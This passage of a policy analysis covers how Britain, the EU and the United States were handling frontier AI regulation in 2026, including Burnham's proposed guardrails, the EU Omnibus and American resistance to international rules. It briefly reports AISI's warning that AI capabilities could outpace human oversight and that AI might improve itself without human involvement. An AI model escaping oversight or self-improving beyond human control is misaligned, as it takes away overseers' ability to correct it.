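If Parliament agreed, British law would come closer to the EU's, since the Commission can already demand access to a model and restrict its sale. But the power to pause training would go further than EU or American state law, neither of which expressly lets officials stop a training run. The committee justified this power by arguing that safeguards must apply during development as well as after release. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

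Two days later, the government replied to the human rights committee. It promised to keep the existing framework under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

### The statement of 30 November

Ten days after that reply, Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that he wanted to start "a new conversation" about AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham read from a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It was especially concerned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which might eventually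 allow AI to improve itself without human involvement.

AISI saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase could come from organisations looking harder for AI in attacks, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that Burnham gave no breakdown. He said the speed and nature of the DWP attack suggested the use of AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible.

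He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly while working inside the companies.
- **Public benefit:** developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from malicious users.

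Two of the guardrails, incident reporting and outside checks, have counterparts in laws or codes elsewhere. The EU and California already require incident reports. The EU Code includes outside checks, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Agreement on these two guardrails would mostly extend existing practice to more countries. Control is harder to turn into a rule because nobody has shown how to guarantee it in more capable systems, and public benefit is more an aim than a duty.

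Burnham hopes G20 members will agree to these principles as the Manchester Compact at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to act before the summit and created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

### What is law and what is a proposal

None of the British measures below required anything of frontier developers by early December 2026.

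| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Testing by AISI | In operation, with developers' consent |
| AI Cabinet committee | Announced by the Prime Minister |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including the clause on foreign AI firms | Before Parliament |
| AI Safety and Security Bill, with a separate regulator | Recommended by a Commons committee |
| Broad AI bill, with a single regulator | Recommended by the human rights committee; no government commitment |
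| AISI on a statutory footing | Recommended by the human rights committee; no government commitment |
| Manchester Compact | Government aim for November 2027 |

Ministers presented a bill as part of their response to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The bill would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it might not have covered the DWP itself. 10 Downing Street said the government would add a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

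When asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He gave no timetable. The Commons committee had argued that seeking an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards.

Burnham has some reason to put the Manchester summit before a bill, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction and could threaten to favour a less demanding country. But a bill that waited for the summit could hardly apply before 2028. The case for waiting is weakest for incident reporting, because the EU and the American states already have working examples and Britain could adopt a compatible duty without first negotiating a new one.

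Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and his government had proposed its clause on AI developers in October, so the DWP attack may not fully explain his statement. The commentator Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought that the attack and AISI's letter were what got the Prime Minister "truly exercised".

The attack probably affected the timing and force of the statement more than its content. Burnham said the content came from conversations with AI companies, AISI and other leaders. His idea of verifiers inside the laboratories resembles a proposal that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, said the principles echoed his committee's report. Britain's own reaction to the attack therefore explains when it acted, but the policy came from people who also advise or negotiate with other governments.

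### How competition for investment loosens rules

Economic rivalry can work against the pressure that incidents create. A government that relaxes a rule may attract investment, but it also accepts more risk. If it considers only its own interests, relaxing the rule looks worthwhile when:

G > s × Δp × H

G is the gain from investment, Δp is the increase in the probability of a disaster, H is the harm the disaster would cause, and s is the share of the harm that would fall on the government's own country.

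Suppose relaxing a rule would bring a country £1 billion of investment, and a disaster would cost £20 billion, all of it within that country. If officials think the change would raise the probability of a disaster by three percentage points, the expected cost is £600 million, so they relax the rule. After a serious incident, they might raise that estimate to eight points, which makes the expected cost £1.6 billion, so they keep the rule.

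If half of the harm would fall abroad, however, the government counts only the £800 million at home and relaxes the rule anyway, leaving other countries to bear the remaining £800 million. This is the main economic argument for an international agreement, since each government would promise not to undercut the others in return for the same promise from them.

Competition for investment should weaken rules on local activity more easily than rules on access to a market. A company can avoid a country's rules on training by training its models elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, for copyright infringement in Britain, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. But a developer that moved its office from Paris to London would still be subject to the AI Act if it sold in the EU.

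Economic rivalry can weaken regulation, because companies may delay products or persuade politicians that strict rules discourage growth. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it the same day, and signed an order in June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the postponement followed an overnight lobbying campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" that could threaten the American lead over China.

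The president signed a very similar order twelve days later. It gave the government up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Mythos helped put testing on the president's agenda, though rivalry with China was part of the reason the testing stayed voluntary and short.

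### What the EU Omnibus postponed

The EU also loosened part of its law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as toys, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments added bans that apply from December 2026, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery.

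The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including against frontier developers, began on schedule, six days after the Omnibus took effect and gave other companies more time. The Commission's original proposal would have expanded the AI Office's role by letting it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

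In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act that would also have covered the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused to delay those duties.

The two sets of rules were probably treated differently in part because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, while the strictest duties for general-purpose models affect a few companies, most of them American. A more technical reason is that European standards bodies had not finished the standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that worries about competitiveness can delay AI rules, but it does little to show that governments are competing to weaken their rules on frontier models.

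In Britain, the human rights committee proposed a law that sorts AI by risk less than two months after the EU had postponed much of its own such law. If Britain adopted that proposal while the EU continued to simplify its rules, British and EU law could become more alike even as the EU moved away from its original position.

### American opposition to foreign and international rules

The United States has also used trade policy against European digital rules. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. A month later the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies.

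These threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the laws on large online platforms. The Commission published its Omnibus proposal five days before Lutnick made his demand in Brussels. Earlier American pressure may still have influenced the proposal, but European companies had been asking for a delay for months. The amendments also kept the duties aimed at American frontier developers, who would probably have benefited most if Washington had been the main cause.

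Washington has opposed international control of AI more consistently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025. A year later, after the summer's incidents, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would resist "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", as Mondaq reports. The incidents did not change the administration's stated position on international authority, although the June order had already given federal agencies a larger role in testing at home.

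That position limits what Burnham can achieve in Manchester. The G20 usually works by consensus and cannot pass binding law. Its members could issue a statement without American support, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when the United States stayed away. But a compact on frontier AI would mean much less without the country where most leading developers are based.

Even if Washington accepted common tests, it would need to spend more to carry out its share of them. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American testing centre at about $10 million, roughly one-eighth of AISI's.

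### Whether Britain is moving closer to the EU

The best evidence that the EU and UK are moving closer is Ursula von der Leyen's plan, announced in September, to work with Canada and the UK on model evaluation and AI security. She also offered to help the leading developers "pace the frontier", a phrase from Amodei's essay, as Mondaq reports. Burnham's guardrails would fit such a partnership, since both leaders want international cooperation and outside checks on developers. Trump, by contrast, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

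Burnham's government was trying to stay close to both the United States and the EU. At the UN he announced a planned AI defence partnership with the United States and presented Britain as a bridge between Washington and Brussels. On 20 November he agreed a package with the EU, which 10 Downing Street promoted as a way to cut costs and create opportunities for young people. But the US partnership was still a plan, and Britain had made its formal testing agreements with Canada and Australia.

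The EU and the UK were therefore closer in diplomacy than in law. The EU's written rules for frontier developers were more like those of California, New York and Illinois than like anything in force in Britain. AISI's voluntary testing still looked more like CAISI's work than like the Commission's enforcement.

The US federal government was willing to control frontier models but, unlike the EU and Britain, did not want to share authority over them internationally. It had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit a release, while the Commission had relied on invitations and Britain on appeals to developers. The political alignment between Britain and the EU would become a legal one if Britain passed an act that made access to models enforceable and formally agreed with the EU on joint evaluations, but the British government had committed to neither.
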